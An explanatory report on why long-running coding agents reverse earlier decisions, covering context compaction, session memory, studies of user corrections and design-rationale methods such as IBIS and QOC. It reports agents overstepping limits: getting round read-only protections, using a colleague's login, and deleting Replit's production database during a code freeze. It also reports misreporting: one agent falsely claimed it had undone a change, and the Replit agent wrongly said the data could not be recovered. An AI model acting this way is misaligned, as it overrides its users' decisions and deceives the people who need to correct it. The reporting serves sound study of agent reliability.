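# Keeping long-running AI agents faithful to earlier decisions

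## What it means for an agent to keep to an earlier decision

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read files, run commands and change programs by itself. Developers give such agents jobs that last for hours or span many sessions. During a job, the developer and the agent make many decisions, such as which library to use, which approach to drop and which part of the system to leave alone. Keeping to an earlier decision means that when the agent returns to the same part of the code, it still follows what they decided, for as long as the decision holds. A human colleague would mostly do this by remembering, but an agent has no such memory because of how it is built.

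### How a coding agent works

The model takes in text and produces text. Everything else belongs to the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, stores its history and selects what the model receives at each step. In Anthropic's product, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on the folder and permissions, and the user's request. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as one that lists the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a message, which can take hundreds of rounds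 for a single user request.

Codex resends the entire conversation because the model retains nothing between calls. Anything an agent "remembers" on Friday about Monday is text in its prompt or in a file it can open.

The prompt must fit in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, and the model's own output counts against that limit. As the conversation nears the limit, the harness performs compaction, which replaces the older history with something shorter so that work can continue. Most harnesses do this at around 90 to 95% of the window by asking the model to summarise its own progress, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) points out that such a summary is a prediction about what the rest of the job will need, and contrasts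 it with mechanical compaction, which keeps or drops entries by type and position under a fixed rule. Codex now uses another method, in which the compacted history includes an encrypted item that people cannot read, so a user cannot check whether it contains a particular decision.

A session is one conversation with its own context window. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that each new session starts without the history of previous ones. The harness does save a transcript to disk, and a user can resume an old session from it, but a fresh session begins without it. What carries over by default is files:

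- The project's own code.
- A context file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which gives the agent standing instructions for the project. Claude Code loads it when a session starts and re-reads the project's main CLAUDE.md after compaction.
- Notes the agent writes for itself, which Anthropic calls auto memory. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of their index, whichever comes first.

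An agent can recover what is on disk, but a rule that exists only in the conversation is lost once a summary leaves it out. Salle and colleagues found that the first summary dropped about a third of one benchmark's rules against cheating.

### A decision about retries

In an invented example, a user runs a mobile app that fetches fresh data from a server every fifteen minutes. On Monday she asks her agent to make the app handle failed fetches. The obvious code retries a failed fetch after a fixed delay of sixty seconds.

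Rensin and Hilton (2016), in *How to avoid a self-inflicted DDoS Attack*, explain how an app like this can overload its server. Normally, a fifteenth of the phones contact the server in any given minute. If the server goes down for one minute, the phones that failed try again a minute later, alongside the phones already due then, and the server gets twice its normal load. After a fifteen-minute outage, every phone is waiting, and all of them retry within the same minute, so the server gets fifteen times its normal load just as it comes back. Requests then pile up, and Rensin and Hilton think the load can easily reach twenty times normal or more. The server may crash again. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish" because each client uses more of the server's time to improve its own chances.

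The user and the agent therefore reject the fixed delay and choose exponential backoff. The wait starts at one minute and doubles after each failure, up to sixteen minutes. They also add jitter, a random adjustment of up to 30% either way, so that phones that failed at the same time do not all retry at once. A four-minute wait, for example, can last anywhere from 2.8 to 5.2 minutes. The agent writes the code, the tests pass, and the user closes her laptop.

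On Friday she asks the agent to tidy up the app's networking code. It finds that the retry function uses thirty lines, with a doubling rule, a cap and a random number generator, for what looks like a three-line job. A fixed delay would be much tidier.

### What counts as a decision

A decision is a choice among alternatives that is meant to determine later actions until someone with authority changes it. Monday's choice was a decision because the user and the agent rejected a real alternative for a reason, and neither meant to argue about it again at the end of the week.

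In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman gives two reasons for deciding things in advance: deliberation uses up time and other resources, and people need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. Once formed, an intention filters out later options that conflict with it. In Bratman's example, he plans to meet a friend in the afternoon and fly home that evening, so he rules out the afternoon limousine to the airport and compares only the taxi and the bus. In the same way, Monday's decision rules out changing the fixed delay when the agent tidies the code on Friday, but the agent can still rename the variables or move the function to another file.

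Keeping to a decision is different from pursuing a goal or following a plan. In the example, the goal is for phones to get fresh data soon after an outage. Both designs serve that goal to some degree, so an agent can reverse the decision while pursuing the goal in good faith, and a finished task is poor evidence that the agent kept to the decision. A plan is larger than a decision. It is a partly filled-in set of steps, which the agent can reorder without changing what was decided.

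A preference is weaker than a decision. If the user likes short functions, the agent should give that some weight whenever it writes one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) says that an intention "is not merely predominant desire"; it involves commitment. An agent that records "we chose backoff" as a preference will later weigh it against brevity, and may well drop it to keep the code short.

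The concept closest to a decision is the side constraint, an instruction about how to work or what not to do, rather than what to produce. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to email Sarah that the user will be late, and from now on to show the user the draft before sending anything. Removing the constraint would leave the goal of telling Sarah intact. The constraint also covers later emails, until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends. The philosopher Robert Nozick used the same term for rights, which he saw as limits on what anyone may do rather than goals to maximise, according to course notes from Pomona College. A side constraint needs no rejected alternative or stated reason, but a decision will often produce a side constraint, as when "no fixed delays in this app" follows from Monday's discussion.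 The rule can then remain after the reasoning behind it is lost.

### Who decided, and who may undo it

A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions it should follow. In the example, the user is the only principal. She could have decided on backoff herself and told the agent to use it. Instead, she and the agent discussed it and she agreed, so the agent made the choice with a principal's approval. But if the agent chose the 30% jitter figure alone, the user may not know that figure exists.

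Harnesses give users some ways to approve an agent's decisions. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project, presents a plan, and edits no source files until the user approves it. A permission prompt gives weaker evidence of agreement, because a user who allows an edit has not necessarily endorsed every choice in it. In recent versions of Claude Code, many users will not see most of these prompts, because interactive sessions start by default in a mode where a separate model reviews actions in the user's place. That review blocks risky actions, but passing it does not mean that a principal has agreed to the design.

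A reversal is sanctioned when someone entitled to change the decision approves the change. Suppose a user rejected a fixed delay on Monday, and on Friday the agent tells her that this is why the function is long and asks whether she wants to revisit the choice. Her "yes" is enough for the new decision to supersede the old one. So is her own request for a fixed delay, although a good agent would mention Monday's decision in case she has forgotten it. But she has to approve the reversal itself. If she accepts an edit labelled "simplify retry code" without knowing that it brings back the design she turned down, her acceptance doesn't seem to authorize the reversal.

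Software architects use decision records, which are short entries that each give a decision, its context, the rejected alternatives and the consequences. According to *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), an article on Martin Fowler's website, a record starts as "proposed" and becomes "accepted" when the team agrees. The team doesn't edit a record after accepting it. If the team changes its mind, it writes a new record, marks the old one "superseded" and links the two. The resulting log shows which decisions governed the work and for how long.

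An unsanctioned reversal is an action that undoes or contradicts a decision still in force, without approval from anyone entitled to change it. A fixed delay on Friday would not be one if the agent used it in a test script that contacts a fake server on the user's own machine, because the delay would overload nobody and Monday's decision did not cover test scripts. It is also not clear that the agent needs permission to change its own 30% to 20%, unless the user has come to rely on the figure.

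### Five ways the decision can fail

Suppose that on Friday evening the app has a fixed sixty-second delay again, and nobody asked the user. Four different failures could have produced this same code, and they need different fixes.

**The decision was never recorded.** Monday's session ended without anyone writing the decision in the context file, a decision record or even a comment. In Friday's new session, the agent can read the backoff code, which shows what it and the user chose but not what they rejected or why. Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), in which Michael Nygard proposed the modern decision record, describes how a newcomer to a project who doesn't know the reasons for a past decision can only blindly accept it or blindly change it. An agent is in the same position at the start of every new session, and if it has been told to tidy the code, it will lean towards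 change.

**The decision was lost.** The agent once had a statement of the decision to work from, but something removed it. Perhaps the user kept Monday's session open all week, and the harness compacted it on Wednesday. The summary accurately recorded that retry handling was finished and the tests passed, but it left out the fixed delay. Or perhaps the agent saved a note on line 240 of a memory index, but the harness loads only the first 200 lines. Woolford and Suzuki list the revival of rejected approaches among users' complaints after compaction. This failure overlaps with the previous one, since a good record on disk would have made the omission from Wednesday's summary harmless.

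**The decision was present but ignored.** The context file contains the line "Retries: exponential backoff with jitter, never a fixed delay". The harness loaded the file on Friday morning, and the line was in the prompt when the agent rewrote the function, but the agent did not connect it to the code it was writing. More storage would not help, because the agent already had the text.

**The agent knowingly overruled it.** This time the agent notes the line, reasons that the app has few users and the server will cope, and makes the change anyway. Even if it is right about the server, the reversal is unsanctioned, because the decision was the user's and the agent could have asked her in one sentence. Distinguishing this from neglect requires seeing the agent's reasoning, which providers of closed models often hide or show only in summary. Even the full reasoning is an imperfect account of why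 the agent made the change.

**The decision was kept after its reason had lapsed.** In this last case, the backoff code is still there on Friday evening and looks fine, but on Thursday the server team introduced a safeguard that Rensin and Hilton also recommend. Each request now carries a retry number, and the server handles all regular fetches but limits retries to a tenth of its load. If the server can reject the excess retries with little work, a fixed delay no longer threatens to bring it down. With backoff, a phone whose fourth retry fails just before the server recovers will wait about another sixteen minutes for its data, whereas with a fixed delay it would try again within a minute. Nygard's warning about blind acceptance applies here, since a team that accumulates decisions it does not understand becomes afraid to change anything.

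If an agent noticed the new safeguard and switched to a fixed delay without telling the user, the change would be correct on engineering grounds but still an unsanctioned reversal. The agent should tell the user that Monday's reason no longer seems to apply, and ask whether to switch. It should not do this every time it comes across the function, since Bratman argues that intentions are useful only if they resist reconsideration by default. It also needs to know the original reason, and the instruction "Use exponential backoff" doesn't include one that it could compare with Thursday's change. *Architecture Decision Record* suggests noting which changes in circumstance should prompt a team to review a decision. On Monday, the user could have done this by adding "Revisit this if the server starts limiting retries."

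## Cases in which coding agents reversed decisions without permission

Researchers have mostly counted broader categories that include reversed decisions without separating them out, such as how often users correct an agent or how often an agent breaks an instruction. These counts are still useful because reports of individual failures, however well documented, don't cover the sessions that went right.

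### How often users correct agents

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers had agreed to log their work. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back on its work in another 45.7%. A turn is one user prompt plus everything the agent does in response. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

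Much of that pushback is unrelated to earlier decisions, since it includes every correction, rejection and failure report. The figure also leaves out reversals that users never noticed. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code added to the project, and developers who work that way may read less of it.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat. A language model extracted the episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done, and a second pass removed unsupported claims, leaving 16,118 episodes. In 38.33% of them the agent had violated an explicit constraint, though many of those constraints would hardly count as decisions (one was a request to stop asking for confirmation). A narrower label, "context loss", covers agents that fail to carry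 forward earlier constraints or decisions. It applies to 4.30% of episodes, or roughly 690. In one of these, the agent went back to a previous interface style, and in another it deleted something the developer had asked it to keep.

Tang and colleagues attributed a further 36.49% of episodes to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. The labelling model had access to what the user had said earlier in the session, but not to what was left in the agent's prompt when the agent acted, so its labels can't establish that agents ignore decisions eight times as often as they lose them. Causes were also hard to judge. Two researchers who labelled the same 100 episodes agreed on the cause only 65% of the time.

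*SWE-Together* (2026), which turns SWE-chat sessions into repeatable tasks with a simulated user, found that better-performing agents received fewer corrections. Tang and colleagues found that episodes per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but that constraint violations made up a growing share of them. One explanation they offer is that training may reward correct code, which tests can measure, more than respect for a developer's constraints.

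About 90% of the episodes caused the developer only extra work or a loss of trust, and 11 of the 16,118 caused damage that was hard to reverse. In the 1,504 episodes with a resolution in the log, the agent corrected itself unprompted 3% of the time, and the developer had to object 91% of the time. The 3% figure probably understates how often agents correct themselves, because an agent that catches its own mistake early gives the developer nothing to object to.

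### Testing agents on the continuation of real sessions

A log records how only one model behaved in a given situation. To compare models, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) took 100 Claude Code sessions from SWE-chat and had other models continue each one from the halfway point.

A language model first picks a natural place to cut a real session, just after the agent has finished a reply. A second model, the auditor, reads everything up to the cut, then writes the user's next messages and the results of the agent's commands, steering towards a chosen scenario. The model under test acts as the agent for up to three exchanges, and a judge scores only what it does after the cut. The test starts from a real session because capable models often recognise an artificial test and behave differently. This seems to make the test more realistic.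 When a judge had to pick the more realistic of two transcripts, it chose the continued session over another real one 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the untouched originals and 29% for scenarios written from scratch.

Lim and Neo ran 100 audits each of Moonshot's Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in each of three scenarios. They define overeagerness as going beyond what a reasonable user would expect while pursuing the user's own goal, and they set a concrete test for it in each scenario.

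| Scenario | What goes beyond the user's authorisation | Rate per 100 audits | Model with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks only "how" and "why" questions | Creating, editing or deleting any file | 6 to 31 | Kimi K3 |
| The agent's login fails, and a colleague's login details are in a nearby file | Working under the colleague's account | 1 to 6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| The agent needs to edit a file that is read-only | Unlocking the file, or writing to it by another route | 87 to 94 | GPT-5.6 Terra |

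The last row is poor evidence that agents overrule decisions. A file may be read-only deliberately or by mistake, and the agent had to edit it to build a feature. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the scenario with a rule in the project's CLAUDE.md against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped getting around the protection entirely, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 audits.

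Two of the three models, then, reversed the decision because nobody had written it where they would read it. That is encouraging, although the rule was fresh in the prompt and the audits were short. Kimi K3 broke the rule in at least two different ways. In one audit it knowingly overruled it, calling it "a hard constraint from the project", reasoning that it needed "to work around it", and trying a series of tricks with Git, the version-control system. In another it ignored the rule in its prompt, at least briefly, and unlocked the file as soon as the write failed. It then reread the rule, left the file alone and put the change somewhere else.

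*Strained Coherence* (2026) identifies the first kind without guessing at motives, by looking for an agent that explicitly acknowledges a conflict in its reasoning and then acts without gathering information, arguing for one side or changing the plan to resolve it. In the login scenario, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that "switching accounts might be risky", and its next sentence was "Let me just try switching accounts."

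The audits have some weaknesses. They simulated the users and command results after the cut, and each model continued from a history that a Claude model had written. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is related to one of the tested models, served as both auditor and judge. One person checked 30 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with all but three of those they could decide. In those three, all from the questions scenario, the agent had changed only comments or documents.

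### Agents that destroy their own correct work

Agents also undo good choices that no user saw. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 914 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports with tests that show whether a fix works. In each of these runs, the agent had edited the right functions but submitted a wrong fix. The paper classed 39.7% of them as "coherence collapse", meaning that the agent reached the right code and then abandoned or broke its own progress.

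The headline figure combines two patterns. In 266 runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times but kept none of those edits, so it may never have had a correct fix. In the other 97, an intermediate edit closely resembled the reference solution, and a later edit overwrote or damaged it. Five of those intermediate edits differed from the reference only in spacing, and all five passed the full set of tests when Kim and colleagues submitted them. Another 25 were nearly identical to the reference.

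One of the five cases came from Qwen3-32B, working on the web framework Django. To fix the bug, the code had to check that a text field had a maximum length before enforcing it. The agent added this check at turn 34. Fourteen steps later, it made the same fix again but replaced a larger block of text, deleting a neighbouring line that the field needed. Its final submission contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

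These cases show that an agent can drop a good choice soon after making it, but they are not unsanctioned reversals, because an agent is free to revise its own draft. The median gap between the near-correct edit and the damage was six steps. The pattern was about as common in the shortest runs as in the longest, so a long history probably doesn't explain it. Repeated failed editing was much more common in long runs, but repeated failures also make a run longer. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

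### What public incident reports can show

Users also describe failures on their tools' public issue trackers. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 such episodes involving Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The main search found 1,161 reports. A script ranked them by signs that the agent had done something consequential, that the user had stated a limit, and that the user had tried to intervene or recover. Yan read 90 of the highest-ranked reports and 16 from an earlier search, and kept 28 that contained the 30 episodes.

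Each episode has a boundary that the user relied on when letting the agent proceed, and a stage at which that boundary stopped holding:

- **Instruction** (4 episodes): the model never received a rule, or did not follow it.
- **Permission** (5): the software that allows or blocks actions did not behave as the user expected.
- **Interface** (5): the screen or a tool's output misinformed the user or the agent.
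- **Executor** (6): the command that ran did something other than what the user had approved.
- **Saved state** (5): a stored snapshot, schedule or refresh changed conditions after the user had set them.
- **Recovery** (5): resuming or restoring work brought back the wrong version.

In 17 of the 30 episodes, the control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered. One Claude Code user kept safety rules in files inside a project's subfolders, which is a documented feature. The harness loaded those rules only when the agent opened a file with a particular reading tool, but the agent was instructed elsewhere in the product to prefer shell commands, so it edited files without receiving the rules. One of its commands wrote an invisible character into a document, and the corrupted file had spread to the backups by the time the user noticed days later. Of the five kinds of failure,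 this is closest to a lost decision, because the rules were on disk but never reached the prompt. Compaction can have the same effect. In one case, an agent deleted messages from a user's inbox after a summary dropped the user's instruction.

A control malfunctioned in only three episodes. In one, a Gemini CLI user had written rules forbidding the agent to delete Git branches, which are separate lines of work on the same project. The tool listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch twice. A contributor to Gemini CLI found that the software loaded the rules but did not apply them to shell commands. The user restored the branch from a remote copy. This episode doesn't quite fit any of the five kinds, because the user had put the decision in the one place where software was supposed to enforce it.

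Yan warns that these counts are not rates, because nobody knows how many sessions the reports came from, and reversals that no one notices never reach an issue tracker. No user in the 30 episodes noticed the problem before the action began, and 16 noticed only after the damage was done. Selection may account for some of this, since the study included only reports of consequential actions and so would have excluded most cases in which a user stopped the agent in time. The list of causes is also incomplete, as each new batch of 30 reports contained technical faults not found in earlier batches.

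In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 issues. An agent violated a constraint or instruction in 221 of them, and 89 involved "contextual forgetting", in which the agent loses track of the state of the work and overrides what the session had established. They rated nearly 60% of the failures as high or critical in severity. In the session logs that Tang and colleagues studied, under 9% of episodes caused any damage. The two teams used different scales, but much of the gap probably arises because people are more likely to report serious failures than minor ones.

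Public reports are also a poor source of examples of the opposite failure, in which an agent follows an outdated decision, because users have less obvious reason to complain about it. Al Hasan and Biswas do describe one agent that relied on an eight-day-old document and tried to overwrite a working production system with redundant code.

### Telling reversals from accidents

An agent can do great damage without reversing any decision. In one of Yan's episodes, Claude Code tried to move some folders at the user's request, found that the destination was not empty, and fell back on a command that deleted the originals, destroying five project directories. The deletion of 48,000 files in September 2026 was also an accident, caused by misread directory links (entries that point to a folder stored elsewhere). Better records of past decisions would not have prevented either loss, but backups and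 safer deletion commands would have helped.

Tang and colleagues describe a developer who wanted to let users log in without passwords. The agent changed the configuration in a way that replaced the store of user accounts and destroyed the existing data. The developer objected furiously, but the agent's next change would have deleted the store again. The first deletion was an accident, as nobody had discussed keeping the store. The second would have reversed a decision the developer had made clear.

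### Three documented cases

In September 2025 a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live web service and told it not to modify any existing code, "only ADD new code" (quoted by Al Hasan and Biswas). The agent modified the service's configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer pointed this out, the agent falsely replied that it had undone the change. It also added a software library without checking its compatibility with the platform. The live service crashed, and the developer had to restore an earlier version in a hurry.

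The agent reversed a decision without permission when it changed the configuration. The instruction was explicit and part of the current task, so the agent probably ignored it or knowingly overruled it. The report doesn't include the reasoning that would show which. The crash was an accident, since adding a library adds new code and the agent could have caused the crash while following the instruction exactly.

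**The Replit database.** In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs the code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. He had also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reported that the agent deleted a live database during the freeze. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin discovered the loss on the ninth day of the project. Dhaka Stream reports that the lost data covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The agent told him the data could not be recovered, but The Stack notes that Replit's documentation describes a rollback that includes database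 changes, and the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said it had backups.

The freeze was plainly a decision, and Lemkin had not lifted it. It is less clear why the agent broke it. According to SFist (2025), the agent admitted that it had "panicked" and disregarded a directive to show all proposed changes first. This confession is weak evidence because the agent wrote it afterwards, in reply to a user who had already told it that there had been a freeze and that it had acted without permission. It would probably have written something similar even if the freeze had dropped out of its context window days before. Lemkin's own post, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, is better evidence. In it, he complains of the agent "constantly ignoring code freezes". If he had been repeating the rule, it was most likely still in the agent's context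 when the agent ignored it. Whatever the cause, the agent had been able to reach the live database while working on a development version, which Masad said "should never be possible".

*My design record ruled out agent-to-agent messaging* describes a developer who works for several organisations and runs separate agent sessions for each, plus one that combines their reports into a daily brief. On 11 August the developer considered having the sessions message each other, but a check of the messaging tool showed that a message arrives only if the receiving session is open and someone is attending to it. The developer therefore ruled messaging out and recorded the reason, along with a rule that the sessions write files and the combining session reads them.

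Six days later, a different session built a briefing step that relied on messages. The session had the goal and the tools but not the earlier conclusion, and its plan looked reasonable. On the first run, the step sent a briefing to a session that had stopped listening for messages two hours earlier, and the tool reported success. On the second run, two days later, it found no session to send to. The work got through both times because the developer had opened the other session by hand and that session had written its file, as the original design intended.

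The developer put this version into use without remembering the earlier decision, so that doesn't seem to count as permission. The record held the choice, the rejected alternative and the reason, but it sat in a folder that the building session never consulted, so the case belongs with the lost decisions. The developer corrected this by moving the rule into the specification that any future builder has to read, and described the two failed runs in the same paragraph because messaging would still look attractive.

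## Why designers rarely record their reasoning

The developer who ruled out messaging between agents wrote down why, but most designers record little beyond the design itself. MIT CSAIL's *Design Rationale* describes how people usually know what a team designed but often don't know why it looks that way or which alternatives the team rejected. Researchers call these reasons and rejected alternatives design rationale. Since 1970 they have built notations and software to help designers record it, but few designers adopted them. Their reasons matter for coding agents too, because an agent can only follow a record that someone has written.

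### IBIS: recording the argument

The first of these notations, Issue-Based Information Systems (IBIS), came from public planning. Kunz and Rittel (1970) proposed it in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* to help groups work through political decisions. CogNexus Institute's *Dedicated to Building Shared Understanding of Wicked Problems* reprints their summary, which mentions three manually operated versions on trial in government agencies.

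Horst Rittel, who taught design and architecture, thought that design problems had no objective test for settling disagreements. Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1991) explain in *Making Argumentation Serve Design* that, on this view, designers settle them by judgement and politics. If Rittel was right, nobody can tell from the finished design alone why one option won, so the record has to include the argument. Noble and Rittel (1988) called the aim transparency, meaning that observers as well as participants can trace how a group reached its decision.

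An IBIS record consists mainly of issues, positions and arguments. An issue is a question, a position is a possible answer to it, and an argument supports or objects to a position. Monday's discussion about retries might look like this:

- **Issue:** How should the app retry a failed fetch?
  - **Position (rejected):** Wait a fixed sixty seconds.
    - **Supports:** The code takes three lines.
    - **Objects to:** After an outage, every phone retries within the same minute and may crash the server again.
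  - **Position (chosen):** Double the wait after each failure, up to sixteen minutes, and vary it at random by up to 30%.
    - **Supports:** The retries spread out, so the server has time to recover.
    - **Objects to:** Some phones will wait about sixteen minutes for data after the server is back.
    - **Issue:** Why 30%?
      - (No position yet.)

An agent that read this on Friday would know that the user had already considered and rejected the shorter code. It would also see that nobody had defended the 30% figure, so it could raise that figure with her more freely than the choice of backoff.

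In 1988 Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman published gIBIS, a graphical version of IBIS that ran on Sun workstations and displayed the discussion as a network. According to The Electronic Labyrinth, the links IBIS allows between elements include "replaces", which a team could use much as architects now mark an old decision record "superseded". According to *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale* (Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues, 2005), researchers at the time expected designers to record their deliberations with such tools during the design session itself, and expected the resulting network to serve as a group memory for whoever maintained the system later.

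### QOC: comparing the options

In 1991, MacLean, Young and colleagues took a different approach in *Questions, Options, and Criteria*. Their notation, QOC, lays out the possible designs and the reasons for choosing among them, regardless of the order in which the designers thought of them. Each question has several options, which the designers assess against the same criteria. MacLean and colleagues wanted QOC to help people reason about the consequences of later changes and to help the original designers communicate with the system's maintainers.

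The table below shows roughly what a QOC record would contain for the question "How should the app retry a failed fetch?" QOC normally uses a diagram with lines between options and criteria, but a table holds the same information.

| Option | Protects a recovering server | Gets fresh data soon after an outage | Keeps the code short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sixty-second delay | Against | For | For |
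| Exponential backoff with jitter (chosen) | For | Against | Against |

The table drops the unanswered question about 30%, since QOC has no natural place for a doubt that nobody turned into an option. But it shows more clearly than the IBIS version what the decision depended on. The fixed delay won on two of the three criteria, and the user rejected it because she cared most about the server. When the server team limits retries on Thursday, the first "Against" no longer holds, and every column then favours the fixed delay or is neutral. An agent with this table would have a specific reason to ask her whether to reopen the decision.

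An agent would also have to read the table carefully, because it doesn't show how much each criterion mattered. If the agent counted the entries on Friday, before hearing about the server's new safeguard, it would find two points to one in favour of the option the user had rejected.

### The trial at NCR

The best-known success for any of these methods came from a software project at NCR, a maker of computers and cash registers, which used IBIS in its ordinary work. In *Report on a Development Project Use of an Issue-Based Information System*, Yakemovic and Conklin (1990) reported that the records helped the team find design errors, and claimed savings from catching them early.

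This is more persuasive than a laboratory demonstration because the people keeping the records had a product to deliver. It also suggests that one condition for success is that recording helps the team doing it while the project is still running, as finding errors did here, and not only a future maintainer. The savings are harder to judge because the estimate depends on a guess about what each error would have cost if the team had found it later, and no comparable team worked without IBIS. Conklin had also helped to create gIBIS.

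Fifteen years later, Buckingham Shum and colleagues, including Conklin, described the industrial trial of gIBIS as a "limited success". The trial encouraged Conklin and others to launch a commercial successor, QuestMap, in the early 1990s. QuestMap had a few cases of long-term industrial use and then disappeared from the market.

In 1994 Simon Buckingham Shum and Nick Hammond reviewed what argument-based notations achieved and how much they demanded of their users. Buckingham Shum and colleagues summarise the review as finding weak evidence that these systems were usable and useful, compared with the effort researchers had put into building them. That leaves open whether a good record would have helped the people who maintained what the designers built. Teams that gave up recording early could not have provided much evidence either way.

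### The writer pays and someone else benefits

In 1988 Jonathan Grudin asked why software for groups so often disappointed its buyers. One of his examples was automatic meeting scheduling. The software can find a free hour only if everyone keeps an electronic calendar up to date, but the person who calls the meetings gains the most. He argued that such products fail because they make some people do extra work while others get the benefit. Companies keep building them because the people who approve them easily see the benefits for people like themselves and overlook the extra work for everyone else.

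This problem is worse for design rationale, because the person who benefits may not have joined the company yet. Buckingham Shum and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect designers to write good rationale purely for a stranger who might someday need it for an unknown task. MIT CSAIL adds that designers find the work dull because designing is the exciting part.

A solo developer with a coding agent is in a better position, because if she writes down her reason on Monday, she is the one who benefits on Friday. But on Monday she doesn't know that the retry function will come up again, and most of her choices never will. Each note takes effort to write and has only a small chance of being useful, so skipping any particular one is reasonable, even if skipping all of them is not. Fischer and colleagues argued that a team that tried to account for all its reasoning would take too many resources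 away from designing. So someone has to guess which decisions will matter, and a decision like the one about retries looks minor until an agent reverses it.

Making recording easier does not solve this. A team could film every meeting with almost no effort, as Buckingham Shum and colleagues point out, but the films would not make a useful archive until somebody added enough structure for a reader to find anything. Claude Code's saved transcripts have the same weakness, since the agent has no particular reason on Friday to search Monday's transcript for an objection if nothing in its context mentions one.

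Buckingham Shum and colleagues tried to make the record useful straight away, a principle they sum up as "value now, value later". With Compendium, a tool that grew out of IBIS and QuestMap, a trained person maps the discussion during a meeting, where everyone can see the map. The participants can check that it includes their point of view, and they come to understand one another's. This suits a contentious meeting with several parties, which is what Rittel had in mind in 1970. However, it is a lot of work for one developer choosing a retry delay, and it needs someone skilled at mapping.

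### Structure before the ideas are ready

Even a willing designer has trouble with the notation. Buckingham Shum filmed software designers as they learned to use QOC on paper, and found that they had to juggle four extra mental tasks. Suppose that on Monday the user had said: "A fixed delay is simpler, but it'll hammer the server when it comes back, so let's back off and add some randomness." To enter that in QOC, she would have to do all of the following:

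- **Unbundling:** separate the two options from the two criteria in her sentence.
- **Classification:** decide what each piece is. "Add some randomness" could be an option of its own or a detail of backoff.
- **Naming:** turn "hammer the server" into a short label that will still make sense in a year, such as "protects a recovering server".
- **Structuring:** link each option to each criterion, including the pairs she never mentioned.

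She would also have to do this while thinking about retries. Buckingham Shum and colleagues reply that the effort has some value in itself, because people understand a problem better when they have to spell out its distinctions. The last task in the list supports this, since filling in the missing pairs would make her notice that backoff delays fresh data, which her sentence had left out. But she would benefit only if she had the time and patience, and if the problem were hard enough to justify the effort.

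In *Formality Considered Harmful*, Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall found the same problem in many kinds of software that have users structure their information. They explain it partly by the fact that users have to commit to a structure too early. People often don't know what kind of thing an idea is until they have worked with it for a while, and a label chosen too soon can be wrong or get in the way. Users who have to classify every thought before saving it will often not save it.

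The notation can also clash with how people design. Buckingham Shum (1995) found that laying out competing options does not suit designers who are developing one complex option in depth. Much of Monday's work was probably like this. Once the user and the agent had settled on backoff, they would have adjusted the first wait, the cap and the jitter together until the whole design seemed right, without comparing finished alternatives. To write that up as a QOC table, they would have to invent options that nobody had considered.

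### What programmers know but cannot write down

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) disputed an assumption behind all these explanations, that designers could record their reasoning if they had enough time and a better tool. He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program solves the problem, which he called a theory. Someone who has this theory can explain why each part is as it is and see how a new demand fits the existing program. The code and its documents capture only part of the theory. In Naur's view, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, and nobody can fully revive it from the documents.

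Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. The second group received the annotated code, lengthy written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the first group. In several important cases, it still proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure, although that structure already allowed a simple solution. The first group spotted these cases immediately. Some years later, after other programmers had taken over without the first group's help, Naur found that the old structure was still visible but that additions had made it useless.

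This example involves only one compiler, but it gives reason to doubt that better records will keep an agent faithful. The second group had more documentation than most coding agents get, and it still reversed design decisions. By Naur's standard, an agent in a new session is even worse off, because it gets no advice from the session that wrote the code.

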